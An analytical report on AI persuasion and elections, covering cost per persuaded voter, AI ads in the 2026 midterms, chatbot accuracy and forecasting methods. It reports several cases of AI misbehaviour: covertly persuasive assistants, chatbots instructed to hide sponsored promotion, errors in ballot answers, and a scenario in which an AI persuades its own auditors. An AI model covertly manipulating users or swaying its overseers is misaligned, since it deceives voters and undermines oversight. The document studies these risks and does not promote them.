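Chen and colleagues note that ad prices tend to rise as a major election approaches, which may explain part of the gap. But they bought their own Meta ads in February and March 2025, well after the election, and paid about $12 to $14 per 1,000 accounts reached. Their comparison therefore uses an election-season price for video but an off-season price for finding people to chat. If an election made Meta's ads six times as expensive, roughly the ratio between Google's highest price and the practitioners' figure, the unpaid route would cost about $450 per voter without any discount.

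The recalculation is a better guide to which method is cheaper than to what either would cost. At $7 a vote, Acronym's $8.9 million campaign against Donald Trump would have won more than 1.2 million votes from the 1.7 million people it targeted, which is implausible. A real campaign would pay more per vote because opinions on tuition fees are easier to change than votes for president, and because the hundredth view of an ad has much less effect than the first.

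### Do people who choose to chat need a discount?

There is a good argument for discounting an advertisement's effect for inattention but not a chatbot's. Much of an advertisement's effect disappears in real life because people look away, while someone who types replies to a chatbot is at least somewhat attentive. The price of a conversation also already includes the cost of reaching people who ignored the invitation. The unpaid Meta ads reached 14,523 accounts to get 55 conversations, and the $3.68 covers reaching all of those accounts. A further discount would therefore count inattention twice.

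The argument is strongest for Prolific, because a campaign that recruited there would repeat the experiment on the same kind of people. It is weaker for Meta, whose users were less willing to engage with the chatbot than the survey participants were and may also have been harder to persuade.

People who accept an invitation to chat may also be unusually open to persuasion. A campaign would benefit from this at first, but its results would get worse as it ran out of willing people and had to coax others into talking.

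Attention doesn't guarantee that people accept an argument, either. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* found no difference between a chatbot that said it was an AI and one that posed as a teacher. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was there to persuade them made it less persuasive. These participants silently argued back more and rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. They also wrote slightly more messages than the control group and stayed longer, so the chatbot lost influence even though people were still paying attention.

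Some discount for chatbots therefore seems right, though probably a smaller one than for advertisements. Whether a chatbot is cheaper after both discounts depends on how much of its effect the advertisement keeps. If the video keeps 1% of its effect at the $50 price, a chatbot must keep at least 48% to be cheaper on Prolific and 74% to be cheaper through unpaid Meta ads. If the video keeps 14%, the chatbot is not cheaper even if it keeps all of its effect.

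### Scaling up to half the country

Chen and colleagues also estimated how many voters a chatbot campaign could win with an unlimited budget. Of the 8,253 users their paid Meta ad reached, 0.88% had a conversation of at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults, about half the total, would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If those conversations raised support by 5 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes.

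The population effect is 0.0088 × 5, or 0.044 percentage points, across everyone who saw the invitation. The campaign would cost about $4.2 million. A state with eight million adults would yield only about 3,500 votes, even if they all saw the ad.

Showing the video once to the same 130 million people would cost $6.5 million and produce 65,000 supporters if it keeps 1% of its effect, or 910,000 if it keeps 14%. On the published assumptions, an invitation to chat and a video produce about the same number of supporters per person reached, because the chatbot's much larger effect applies to fewer than one person in a hundred.

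Neither method can reach everyone. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign would reach 42 million people, which gives 21,000 new supporters at the 1% discount. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so the cheapest chatbot route would run out of people after gaining about 5,500 new supporters.

The 57,000 figure is probably too high. Chen and colleagues point out that a university ran the ads, and people tend to respond more to universities than to other sponsors. Meta's software also targets users who are likely to respond, so the first 8,000 people it finds may be more willing than the next hundred million. The estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only 73 conversations, and chance alone makes anything from about 45,000 to 72,000 votes plausible.

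### Costs in 2026

Chatbots have become more persuasive since Chen and colleagues made their estimate. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, newer models increased support on the tuition question by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short human video. The researchers measured only the immediate effect. If it fades in the same proportion as the 2025 calculation assumed, from 13 points to 5, the chatbot's lasting effect is about 7.8 points and its undiscounted cost falls to between $31 and $47 per voter. With equal discounts, the chatbot still costs 32 to 49 times as much as the advertisement.

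Cheaper models would hardly change these figures, because almost all of the money goes on finding people who are willing to chat. Running the model accounted for 5 cents of the $3.68, so a free model would have reduced the cost per voter from $74 to $73. Newer models write more. The typical conversation in Chen, Kalla and Le's November 2025 experiment contained 757 words from the chatbot, compared with 281 in the earlier study's second experiment. If running costs rose in proportion, the cost per voter would be about $75.

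A campaign that already relies on human conversations could save a great deal by switching to AI, while one that relies on advertisements would pay more to reach people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour to ask for donations in conversations that typically lasted ten minutes. That is about £23 of labour per conversation, even with no waiting between conversations.

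### Does exposure matter more than persuasiveness?

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how a message affects someone who sees it. Audiences differ in size far more than messages differ in strength, so an average message with a huge audience usually has a larger total effect than an excellent one with an average audience. Suppose one post moves each of its 20,000 readers by 3 scale points, and another moves each of its two million readers by 1 point. The second post produces about 33 times as much total movement.

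Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues accept this point even though their own AI out-argued champion debaters. They add that platforms may tighten identity checks as AI improves, which would keep persuasive systems from reaching much of their intended audience.

The comparison between chatbots and video fits the essay's argument, because the two differ far more in the cost of reaching someone than in persuasiveness. On the tuition question, newer chatbots are about 1.5 times as persuasive as the video, but a conversation costs at least 48 times as much as a view.

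But even when exposure accounts for most of the difference between posts that are already circulating, a campaign with a fixed budget may find exposure harder to improve than the message. In the cost formula, doubling a message's effect saves exactly as much as halving the price of exposure. Reaching twice as many people usually means buying twice as many ads, while the only added cost of a message that is twice as effective is the cost of finding it.

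The argument is also weaker in some situations:

- **The audience is fixed.** Two candidates in a televised debate reach the same viewers, so only their persuasiveness can differ.
- **A few people decide.** Someone lobbying a committee of 20 legislators gains nothing from an audience of millions.
- **Most messages have almost no effect.** If the average message moves people by 0.01 points, one that moves them by 1 point is a hundred times more persuasive. Field trials in general elections suggest that averages this close to zero are realistic.

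*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI as a whole. It predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news, and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. It predicts larger effects in two areas. AI makes it easier for groups with few resources to produce material and monitor what others are saying, and governments that control AI development could build their preferred narratives into the technology.

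### Chatbots that people already use

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay to reach its users, and neither does a government that controls the company. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with a covertly persuasive assistant, is the best test of what such an owner could achieve. The researchers also treated a question about a basic income of $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot measure. Covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation.

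On a service with ten million users, 1 point would be 100,000 people. Winning that many supporters at $74 each would cost a campaign $7.4 million. But the interval includes zero, so the owner might gain nothing.

Free access to users did not guarantee that they would encounter the argument. The researchers chose basic income partly because economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, often enough to provide openings. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, so an owner who wanted to change opinions on those issues would have had far fewer natural openings.

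Even so, missed exposure mattered less than persuasiveness in this case, the reverse of the essay's usual pattern. Allowing for users who never heard the argument only doubles the estimated effect, and the open conversation is still about five times as persuasive.

The results are different when users raise the subject themselves. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a chatbot that helped people choose products while promoting some of them. When participants knew about the promotion and saw a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% chose a promoted product. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, 40.7% did. Some of these people would have chosen the same products anyway, so the percentages are not effect sizes. Shoppers have already asked for a recommendation, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to make one, but users ask chatbots about politics much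 less often.

An owner could have its chatbot raise politics more often or argue more openly, but users might like it less. The researchers took the opening messages of 437 conversations from the covert group and generated new replies under openly persuasive instructions. They then scored the covert and the openly persuasive replies with a program that predicts which replies users prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher.

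The owner's main cost may therefore be lost customers. Suppose persuasion drives away one user for every voter it persuades, and an average user is worth $100 to the company. Each persuaded voter then costs $100, the same as in the published estimate for advertisements. Users in the experiment did not cut back, but the researchers were paying them, so nobody yet knows how many unpaid users would leave.

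## What was observed in elections and everyday chatbot use

Campaigns already run AI-made ads, and voters ask chatbots about their ballots. Both happen on a far larger scale than any experiment, but nobody randomly assigns who sees the ads or uses the chatbots, so their effects are hard to separate from those of everything else in an election.

James Talarico, a Democrat who ran for the US Senate in Texas in 2026, was one of that year's main targets of deepfakes, AI-made recordings of real people doing or saying things they never did. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an ad from his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, in which a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico won, but his victory can't establish that AI-generated ads didn't sway voters. That conclusion, stated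 in the title of Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), may be correct.

### What an election result can show

To find the effect of the deepfakes, one would have to compare the result in Texas with the same election without them. In that election, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if the advertisements had made voters sympathise with him.

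Republican groups paid for most of the AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and their party lost heavily, but many other things also influenced the result. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) describes a campaign in which the Republican president was unpopular and voters were worried about prices. Suppose Republicans lost 4 percentage points because of these conditions and regained 0.5 through AI advertisements. They would do 3.5 points worse than before, the same as if they had lost 3 points because of the conditions and another 0.5 because the advertisements backfired.

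Comparing races with many AI advertisements to races with few doesn't isolate the advertisements' effect, because campaigns choose where to use them. If candidates who are behind are more willing to try a risky deepfake, AI advertisements will be more common in losing campaigns even if the advertisements help.

Polls are a poor substitute for knowing how an election would have gone without AI content. In May 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reported AI-enabled interference in 19 of the 112 national elections it had examined. It saw no clear sign that the results differed from what polls had suggested. But polls are often wrong by a few points, which could hide a smaller effect. And if AI content had changed people's minds before the last polls, those polls would already have included its effect.

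The absence of visible effects is still some evidence against large ones. Suppose an effect of 5 percentage points would leave obvious traces in 80% of elections, and an effect of 0.2 points in 2%. Finding no traces in one election would then cut the odds of the large effect, relative to no effect, by 80%, and those of the small effect by only 2%.

### Why reviewers thought the fears about 2024 were exaggerated

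Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence from elections in 2023 and 2024, when nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. They concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on the results, and that politicians' own willingness to lie and break other norms mattered much more. Some commentators had predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon" for the 2024 elections.

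Simon and Altay relied on reported cases and on earlier research into why people vote as they do, including the field trials in which campaign advertising had little effect. They did not estimate how many votes AI had changed. Party loyalty, social identity and personal circumstances shape most votes before a campaign begins. Simon and Altay also noted that campaigns and other groups had spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections, so AI content had to compete with a great deal of other material.

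Simon and Altay's *Generative AI and elections*, an excerpt from the review, breaks down the fear that AI will flood elections with misinformation into three premises. AI must produce more misinformation than reliable information, people must see it, and it must then influence them. Simon and Altay grant the first for the sake of argument and consider the second the main bottleneck. People who consume a lot of misinformation mostly go looking for it, and the internet already has more than they can read. Someone who reads ten false stories a week when 1,000 are available will probably still read about ten when 10,000 are.

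They make a similar argument about quality. A low-quality phone video shared by the BBC has more influence than a polished one from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve a video's quality but can't easily make its source more trustworthy.

These arguments apply well to mass-produced posts, which have to find an audience, but less well to chatbots, because a person who asks a chatbot a question is already paying attention. The review also relied partly on experiments with GPT-4 and on an assessment that AI's persuasive effects were small, and newer chatbots have since shifted opinion considerably more.

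In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that advanced models can persuade people, but argues that the main evidence comes from participants who were paid to talk to them. The difficulty of using advertisements to recruit people to chat supports this point well. He also predicts that people will learn to discount chatbots they distrust, as they already do with politicians and newspapers, though this may not apply to an assistant that someone has trusted for years.

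### What the trackers could have missed

Attempts to count AI content in the 2024 elections found little of it. The Alan Turing Institute identified 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in Britain's general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. A viral case is evidence that people saw the content, but it doesn't show that any of them changed their vote.

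Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, describe an attempt to build a broader archive of AI use in American campaigns, which ended up with 71 examples. Three other databases had fewer than 100 each. Researchers at Purdue University, who included posts by ordinary users, had just under 500 going back to 2017. These figures count the examples produced, including satire and openly labelled material as well as deception.

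The team's method explains why the number was so low. Political consultants submitted very few examples, perhaps because voters dislike the technology. Research assistants therefore went through Meta's and Google's advertising archives by hand, looking for a small grey line that read "digitally created", because the downloadable data did not include this label.

If trackers published how much their lists overlapped, outsiders could roughly estimate how many cases they had all missed. Two independent lists of 70 cases that shared 35 would suggest a total of about 70 × 70 / 35 = 140. If they shared only seven, the total would be about 700. Real lists aren't independent, because every tracker finds the famous cases, so this method would probably underestimate the total.

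Brennen and colleagues agree that the worst predictions for 2024 did not come true, but they think it was equally hasty to declare that AI had made no difference. They are especially interested in local and state races. Their examples include a candidate for governor who created deceptively altered images and a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with a language model.

A small effect could decide such a race without anyone noticing. Suppose 20,000 people vote and the winner leads by 100. If 51 of the winner's voters had switched sides, the other candidate would have won. That is about a quarter of one percent of everyone who voted, too small a change for an ordinary poll to detect. At Chen and colleagues' highest estimate of $74 per persuaded voter, persuading those 51 people would cost less than $4,000. Winning actual votes would probably cost more, though voters tend to know less about local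 candidates than about presidential ones.

AI could also damage trust in elections without helping any candidate. Simon worries less about persuasive messages than about governments, parties and news organisations using AI carelessly, which might make people trust them less. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a March 2026 survey in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. The survey measured what people expected before the election, not how much misinformation they saw. A loss of trust could affect every candidate equally and not change the result, so researchers would have to look for it in repeated surveys and then separate AI's contribution from a decline in trust that began long before.

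### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI much more openly in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, published several counts during the year. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) is the source for the November figure and cites the journalism organisation Poynter.

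| Time of count | AI advertisements found | Spending to show them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | more than $137 million |
| Reported 12 November | – | $187 million |

The advertisement counts measure how many ads were produced, and the dollar figures measure what campaigns paid for exposure. None of these figures measures how many people watched the ads or whether the ads affected voters.

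The Wesleyan Media Project found the advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for AI images in advertisements it was already tracking, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The commercial firm AdImpact supplied spending estimates. The project's co-director, Michael Franz, says in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the count is certainly too low, because the group catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses of AI.

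The spending figures can also exaggerate AI's role. Rogelberg notes that some advertisements used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, yet the total includes all the money spent showing them. Most of that money bought airtime that the campaigns might otherwise have used for conventional advertisements. To measure what AI added, a researcher would have to compare each AI advertisement with the one the campaign would have run instead.

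One possible benefit of AI is cheaper production, though the gain to campaigns would be modest. The 220 advertisements found by October cost an average of about $620,000 each to show. If AI saved $50,000 on making an advertisement, the campaign could show it about 8% more often.

AI advertisements were still a small part of the campaign. By early September the Wesleyan Media Project had identified just under $80 million of spending on them, less than 3% of spending on all political advertisements, which had already reached almost $3 billion by 9 August.

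Nevertheless, many people probably saw the advertisements. At $50 per thousand views, the price practitioners gave Chen and colleagues for video, $187 million would buy about 3.7 billion views, or roughly 14 per American adult. Actual prices vary a lot between television and the internet, and viewers in contested states would have seen far more than the average. But paid advertisements clearly don't have the problem that the Russian accounts had in 2016, when their posts rarely appeared in most users' feeds.

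Rogelberg reports that the Wesleyan group found less than $50,000 of spending on AI advertisements in 2024. The increase in spending shows how quickly campaigns adopted the technology, but not that the advertisements worked, since a campaign may copy its rivals or use AI because it is cheap.

Rogelberg also reports that more than 70% of the AI videos found by October carried no disclosure. This figure is another measure of production, and the true share is probably higher, because AI advertisements with a disclaimer are easy to find and subtle ones without a disclaimer are likely to be missing from the count. According to FiftyPlusOne, at least 29 states had passed laws that ban or restrict AI in campaign advertisements, but there was no federal requirement to label AI advertisements.

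Labelling an advertisement as AI might not stop it from affecting viewers. Travis Ridout, another co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that viewers who recognise an advertisement as AI may still be influenced by its false claims. Others may decide that they can't believe anything, so facts would matter less to how they vote.

Campaigns also used AI to hold text-message conversations with voters. CBS News reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, adopted the technology even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". The programs draw on campaign-approved material, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, but that figure measures capacity. It doesn't show how many people replied, which is needed to estimate exposure, or whether the conversations persuaded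 anyone.

Assessments since the election have not settled the question. Javaid reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI in advertisements. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, write that fundamental questions remain about how reliable and effective the technology is. They were summarising a meeting of researchers and policy experts held days before the vote, so their judgement does not take the results into account.

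### Asking a chatbot about a ballot

Before the midterms, Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which he already used for meal planning and job hunting. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes him and several other voters who used chatbots to compare candidates, check viral claims and learn about races with little news coverage.

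NPR cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information. These figures imply that roughly one adult in five searches with a chatbot, but they don't show how many people ask about voting or what answers they get.

Even a small share would be a large audience. One in five of the country's roughly 260 million adults is more than 50 million people, and if a tenth of them asked a chatbot about their ballot, that would be over five million. By comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign could get only about 1.1 million conversations by advertising a chatbot to half the country's adults.

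The users also come to the chatbot without being paid and raise the subject themselves, which was the main thing missing from the eight-week experiment with covert persuasion.

But these conversations differ from the ones in persuasion experiments, where researchers usually choose the issue and the chatbot's side. Johnson chose his own questions and told ChatGPT what he valued, and ChatGPT said it should not try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote. Participants in an experiment may have no interest in the subject, while someone looking up an unfamiliar race wants an answer and may know very little about the candidates. That could make them easier to influence than a paid participant, even though the chatbot isn't trying to persuade them.

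Users can also steer a chatbot's answers. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbots may select information that reinforces what users already think. An average could miss this effect even if it is large for individuals. If half of users move from 40 to 35 on a 0 to 100 scale and the other half move from 60 to 65, everyone has become more extreme but the average is still 50.

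A consistent tilt, even an unintended one, would be more likely to change an election. ChatGPT told Johnson that it had found less immigration material from the Democratic candidate for Senate than from her Republican opponent, the incumbent. If chatbots usually give fuller answers about candidates with long public records, they could favour incumbents. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but if such a tilt raised the incumbents' share by 1 percentage point among five million users, it would win them 50,000 votes across the country.

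### Errors in the answers

Between February and August 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute at New York University, tested how popular chatbots responded to false claims about elections. The testers posed as people who sympathised with conspiracy theories and pressed the chatbots when they disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every theory, although Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that he had expected them to give in.

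The details were less reliable. Half the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. One in three had a factual error, and one in three had broken links or misleading citations, so roughly one in six must have had both. Norden explained that many of the broken links led to government pages the Trump administration had taken down. In those cases, the chatbot's claim could be correct even though the user could not check it.

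These figures measure the quality of what chatbots produce in tests, not how often real users received wrong answers or whether they believed them. The tests also used familiar theories, such as the claim that voting machines were rigged, which fact-checkers have answered many times. A chatbot would have more trouble with a new false claim on election day, because it might find little reliable information about it.

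McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots also got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates. A recommendation might persuade someone, but a wrong deadline or polling place could stop them from voting without changing their opinion. A study that measured only attitudes would miss that harm.

### How often do chatbots persuade without instructions?

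Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined whether chatbots use persuasive techniques without being told to. They took 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each into a question. Five language models then answered simulated users, who replied in 15 styles, such as arguing or asking for advice. They ran the conversations with and without instructions to be persuasive, producing 6,000 in total.

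Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the five models tested, used a list of 40 persuasion techniques to label each reply. When the chatbots were not instructed to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies to Reddit posts contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts.

The list of techniques behind the 99.96% figure includes ordinary features of a helpful answer, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of chatbot replies and 22.6% of human ones. Encouragement, also on the list, appeared in more than half of replies about mental health. A chatbot could use both while helping someone act on a decision they had already made.

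Length could explain part of the gap between AI replies and human comments. If each sentence had a 20% chance of containing a technique, a three-sentence comment would contain at least one about 49% of the time, and a 20-sentence reply about 99% of the time. The labels are also uncertain. When two experts labelled a sample of AI replies, their agreement averaged 0.60 across techniques, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

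The audit therefore measures the style of what chatbots produce. Poungpeth and colleagues included no human users, so they could not measure changes in opinion, and they did not test whether the replies favoured one side. In a political audit, researchers could ask the same question while posing as users with different views, and check whether the answers pushed those users in a consistent direction. To learn whether the answers changed people's opinions, they would also need to randomly assign real users to different versions of the chatbot.

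### Covert operations that companies caught

AI companies publish threat reports about people they catch misusing their systems. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one that OpenAI published in October 2026. Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them, according to Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University.

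The figure of almost 100 is the number of attempted placements. Estimating exposure would require knowing how many stories appeared and how many people read them, and even those counts would not show whether readers believed the stories.

The operatives' method matters more than the number. Simon and Altay argued that AI can't easily make a source more trustworthy, but these operatives relied on the trust that readers already had in a real news outlet. They also reached its audience, so they didn't have to build a following for a fake account.

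Earlier operations seem to have had little success. In May 2024, in its first report on such operations, OpenAI rated five of them for spread on a scale of one to six, and none scored above two. An operation whose stories reach the mainstream media would score at least four. Meta reported that during major elections that year, AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified. That figure is a share of the false content they checked, so it doesn't measure how many people saw AI content or how strongly it affected them.

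All of these reports leave out operations that nobody caught. OpenAI can watch what people do with ChatGPT, but not what they do with an open model on their own computers. The operations it catches may also be the careless ones, which would make covert campaigns look less effective than they are.

A large success would be hard to hide, because an account with millions of readers attracts journalists, rival campaigns and company investigators. Many small audiences would be easier to miss. A hundred stories in different local newspapers, each with 5,000 readers, could reach half a million people without any one story appearing to go viral.

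## How a forecaster can combine the evidence

Nobody can check a forecast that AI persuasion will have a "large effect" until the forecaster says what it will affect. It could mean any of four things:

- the effect per exposure
- the population effect
- a changed result, in one particular election or in any election
- influence over a few people whose decisions matter a great deal, such as judges or ministers

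The same evidence supports different estimates for people who talk to a chatbot and for the whole population. A forecaster could sensibly estimate that a leading chatbot will move paid British participants 8 to 15 scale points on a policy issue, because several experiments have measured that effect. The population effect in the same year could be under a tenth of a point, because few people would have had such a conversation.

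Even a small effect across the population can change election results. Suppose AI persuasion improves a candidate's margin by 0.1 percentage points, and that without it the margin is equally likely to be anything from a 10-point loss to a 10-point win. AI then changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by less than 0.1 points. The probability of that is 0.1 / 20, or 0.5%. Across 400 such independent races, the chance that AI changes at least one result is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%. A forecaster can therefore consider AI very unlikely to change the result of a particular race while expecting it to change at least one of the 400.

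The population effect can't be used to predict influence over a few decision-makers. Suppose a committee is about to vote 5 to 4, and a trusted AI adviser has an independent 5% chance of changing the mind of each member of the majority. One changed vote would reverse the decision, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even though average opinion in the country doesn't change. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an AI system with harmful goals of its own persuades the people whose job is to audit it. The main chatbot experiments recruited ordinary members of survey panels, so their results are weak evidence of how a judge or an auditor would respond.

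### The method

1. Write down the quantity, the population, the date and the comparison. "The change in average support for a ballot measure on voting day, compared with the same campaign without AI conversations" is specific enough.
2. Split the forecast along the chain from exposure to population effect: reach, effect per exposure, persistence and the offset from opponents' replies.
3. Give each factor a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, using the kind of study that measures it best. Recruitment trials and usage records are best for reach, randomised experiments for effect per exposure, and follow-up surveys for persistence.
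4. Apply one discount for any flaw that all the studies share.
5. Multiply the distributions, rather than multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together.
6. Compare the answer with field trials, which measure most of the chain at once, and look for a mistake if the two are far apart.

In a hypothetical forecast about a campaign chatbot and a ballot measure, reach is the share of adults who have a real conversation with the chatbot, so it already excludes people who ignore the invitation.

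| Factor | 90% range | Middle value | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.1% to 10% | 1% | few people accept invitations to chat, but many already use chatbots |
| Effect per exposure | 2 to 8 scale points | 4 | survey experiments, discounted because participants were paid |
| Persistence until voting day | 10% to 50% | 22% | follow-ups after one month and ten months |

The middle estimate is 0.01 × 4 × 0.22, or about 0.009 scale points. The range around it is easier to find with logarithms, because they turn multiplication into addition. If the factors are independent, their variances on the log scale add up. Each factor's variance is proportional to the square of its range's width, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the high end to the low end.

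| Factor | High end ÷ low end | Width (natural log) | Width squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100 | 4.61 | 21.2 | 82% |
| Effect per exposure | 4 | 1.39 | 1.9 | 7% |
| Persistence | 5 | 1.61 | 2.6 | 10% |

The squared widths add up to 25.7, whose square root is 5.07. Converting back from logarithms gives a 90% range of 0.0007 to 0.11 scale points, a ratio of about 160 between the high and low ends. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together would have given a ratio of 2,000, which is much too wide because all three factors are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction.

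The average of this distribution is about 0.03 points, more than three times the middle estimate of 0.009, because a few outcomes with very high reach raise it. The middle estimate is better for predicting a typical outcome, but the average is better for deciding how much to spend on prevention, since rare large effects account for much of the expected harm.

### Why more survey experiments would barely narrow the forecast

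If experiments measured the effect per exposure exactly, the forecast's range would shrink from a factor of 160 to about 130. Narrowing the range for reach from a factor of 100 to 10 would shrink the forecast's range to a factor of about 23. Usage records from the companies that run chatbots would therefore help this forecast much more than another large experiment.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a related point about how much existing content varies, but variation isn't the same as uncertainty, since a platform can know the exact audience for each post even when audiences vary enormously. If the forecaster in the example had exact figures for reach, persistence would account for 57% of the remaining variance and effect per exposure for 43%, and experiments would be worth paying for again.

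Running more experiments also can't remove an error that they all share. Suppose each estimate has one error that is unique to the study, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the natural log scale, and another that every study shares because they all pay their participants, with a standard deviation of 0.4. With one study, the top of the 90% range is 5.2 times the bottom. Averaging nine studies reduces that factor to 3.9, and averaging infinitely many reduces it only to 3.7. A forecaster who treated all the errors as independent would calculate a factor of 1.7 for nine studies, which is much too narrow.

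The forecaster should therefore average the studies first and then apply the discount for paid participants, with its own uncertainty, to the average.

The factors may also be correlated. A campaign that expands beyond its keenest users may find the rest harder to persuade, so higher reach would tend to come with a smaller effect. If the logarithms of reach and effect have a correlation of −0.5, the example's range narrows from 160-fold to about 80-fold. A likeable assistant might instead attract more users and also persuade them better, and a correlation of 0.5 would widen the range to about 290-fold.

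A forecaster has to treat opponents' replies separately because their effect is subtracted from the campaign's, and the result can be negative, which a log scale can't represent. The simplest solution is to have a computer draw random values for the effect of each side's campaign thousands of times, subtracting one from the other each time. Even if the two sides cancel out on average, one of them will still gain in many of the simulated elections.

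### How far a null result should move a forecaster

Bayes' rule says how to revise a belief after seeing a result:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the prediction is right / chance of the result if there is no effect)

At the usual 5% significance threshold, a study of something with no effect returns a null result 95% of the time. If the prediction is right, the chance of a null result depends on whether the study was large enough to detect the predicted effect. The table shows how a null result changes a forecaster's confidence in the prediction, starting from 50% and assuming that the only alternative is zero effect.

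| Chance that the study would detect the predicted effect | Chance of a null result if the prediction is right | Confidence after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 49% |
| 22% | 78% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 80% | 20% | 17% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% |

How much a null result should reduce confidence in a prediction depends on the size of the predicted effect. In their study of Russian accounts in 2016, Eady and colleagues estimated the effect on Donald Trump's vote with a standard error of about 0.59 percentage points. With that standard error, the study had a 22% chance of detecting an effect of 0.7 points, so a forecaster who was 50% confident in an effect of that size should still be 45% confident after a null result. The chance of detecting a 3-point effect was over 99%, so the same null result should reduce confidence in that prediction to almost zero.

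Treating the result only as "null" also discards information. The estimate was −0.18 points, slightly in the opposite direction from the predicted 0.7. If a forecaster uses that estimate and assumes that its error follows a bell curve, their confidence in the 0.7-point effect falls to about 25%. The calculation allows only for sampling error, so any bias in the study would make that figure unreliable.

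The anti-Trump advertising trial by Aggarwal and colleagues was much more precise. They estimated an effect on turnout of −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.12. A forecaster who had been 50% confident in a half-point increase should now consider it almost impossible, but one who had been 50% confident in a 0.1-point increase should still be about 32% confident. Even with two million people, the trial could not rule out effects large enough to matter in a close race.

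A null result should hardly change a forecast if both sides of the argument expected it. Someone who thinks chatbots will be highly persuasive could also have predicted that a few Russian tweets in a crowded feed would have no detectable effect, so that null result is about equally likely whether the person is right or wrong about chatbots. A null result from a trial in which voters talked for months to a chatbot designed to persuade them should change the forecast much more, because that person would have expected an effect.

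A forecaster also needs to weigh positive results by the study's chance of detecting the predicted effect. If that chance is 10%, a significant result only doubles the odds that the prediction is right, because such a result would appear 5% of the time even if there were no effect. If the chance is 80%, a significant result multiplies the odds by 16.

### Do more capable models persuade better?

For single messages, model size seems to matter little among the largest models. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 that increasing model size brought diminishing gains in persuasion when people read one political message. Chen, Kalla and Le note that the most advanced of the 24 models compared were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. A short message leaves little room for improvement once a model can write clearly and stay on the subject.

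Scale had a clearer benefit in conversations. In the 19-model study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added an estimated 1.59 scale points to its persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was 1.83 points among models that the team had fine-tuned for conversation in the same way, which is a fairer test of size.

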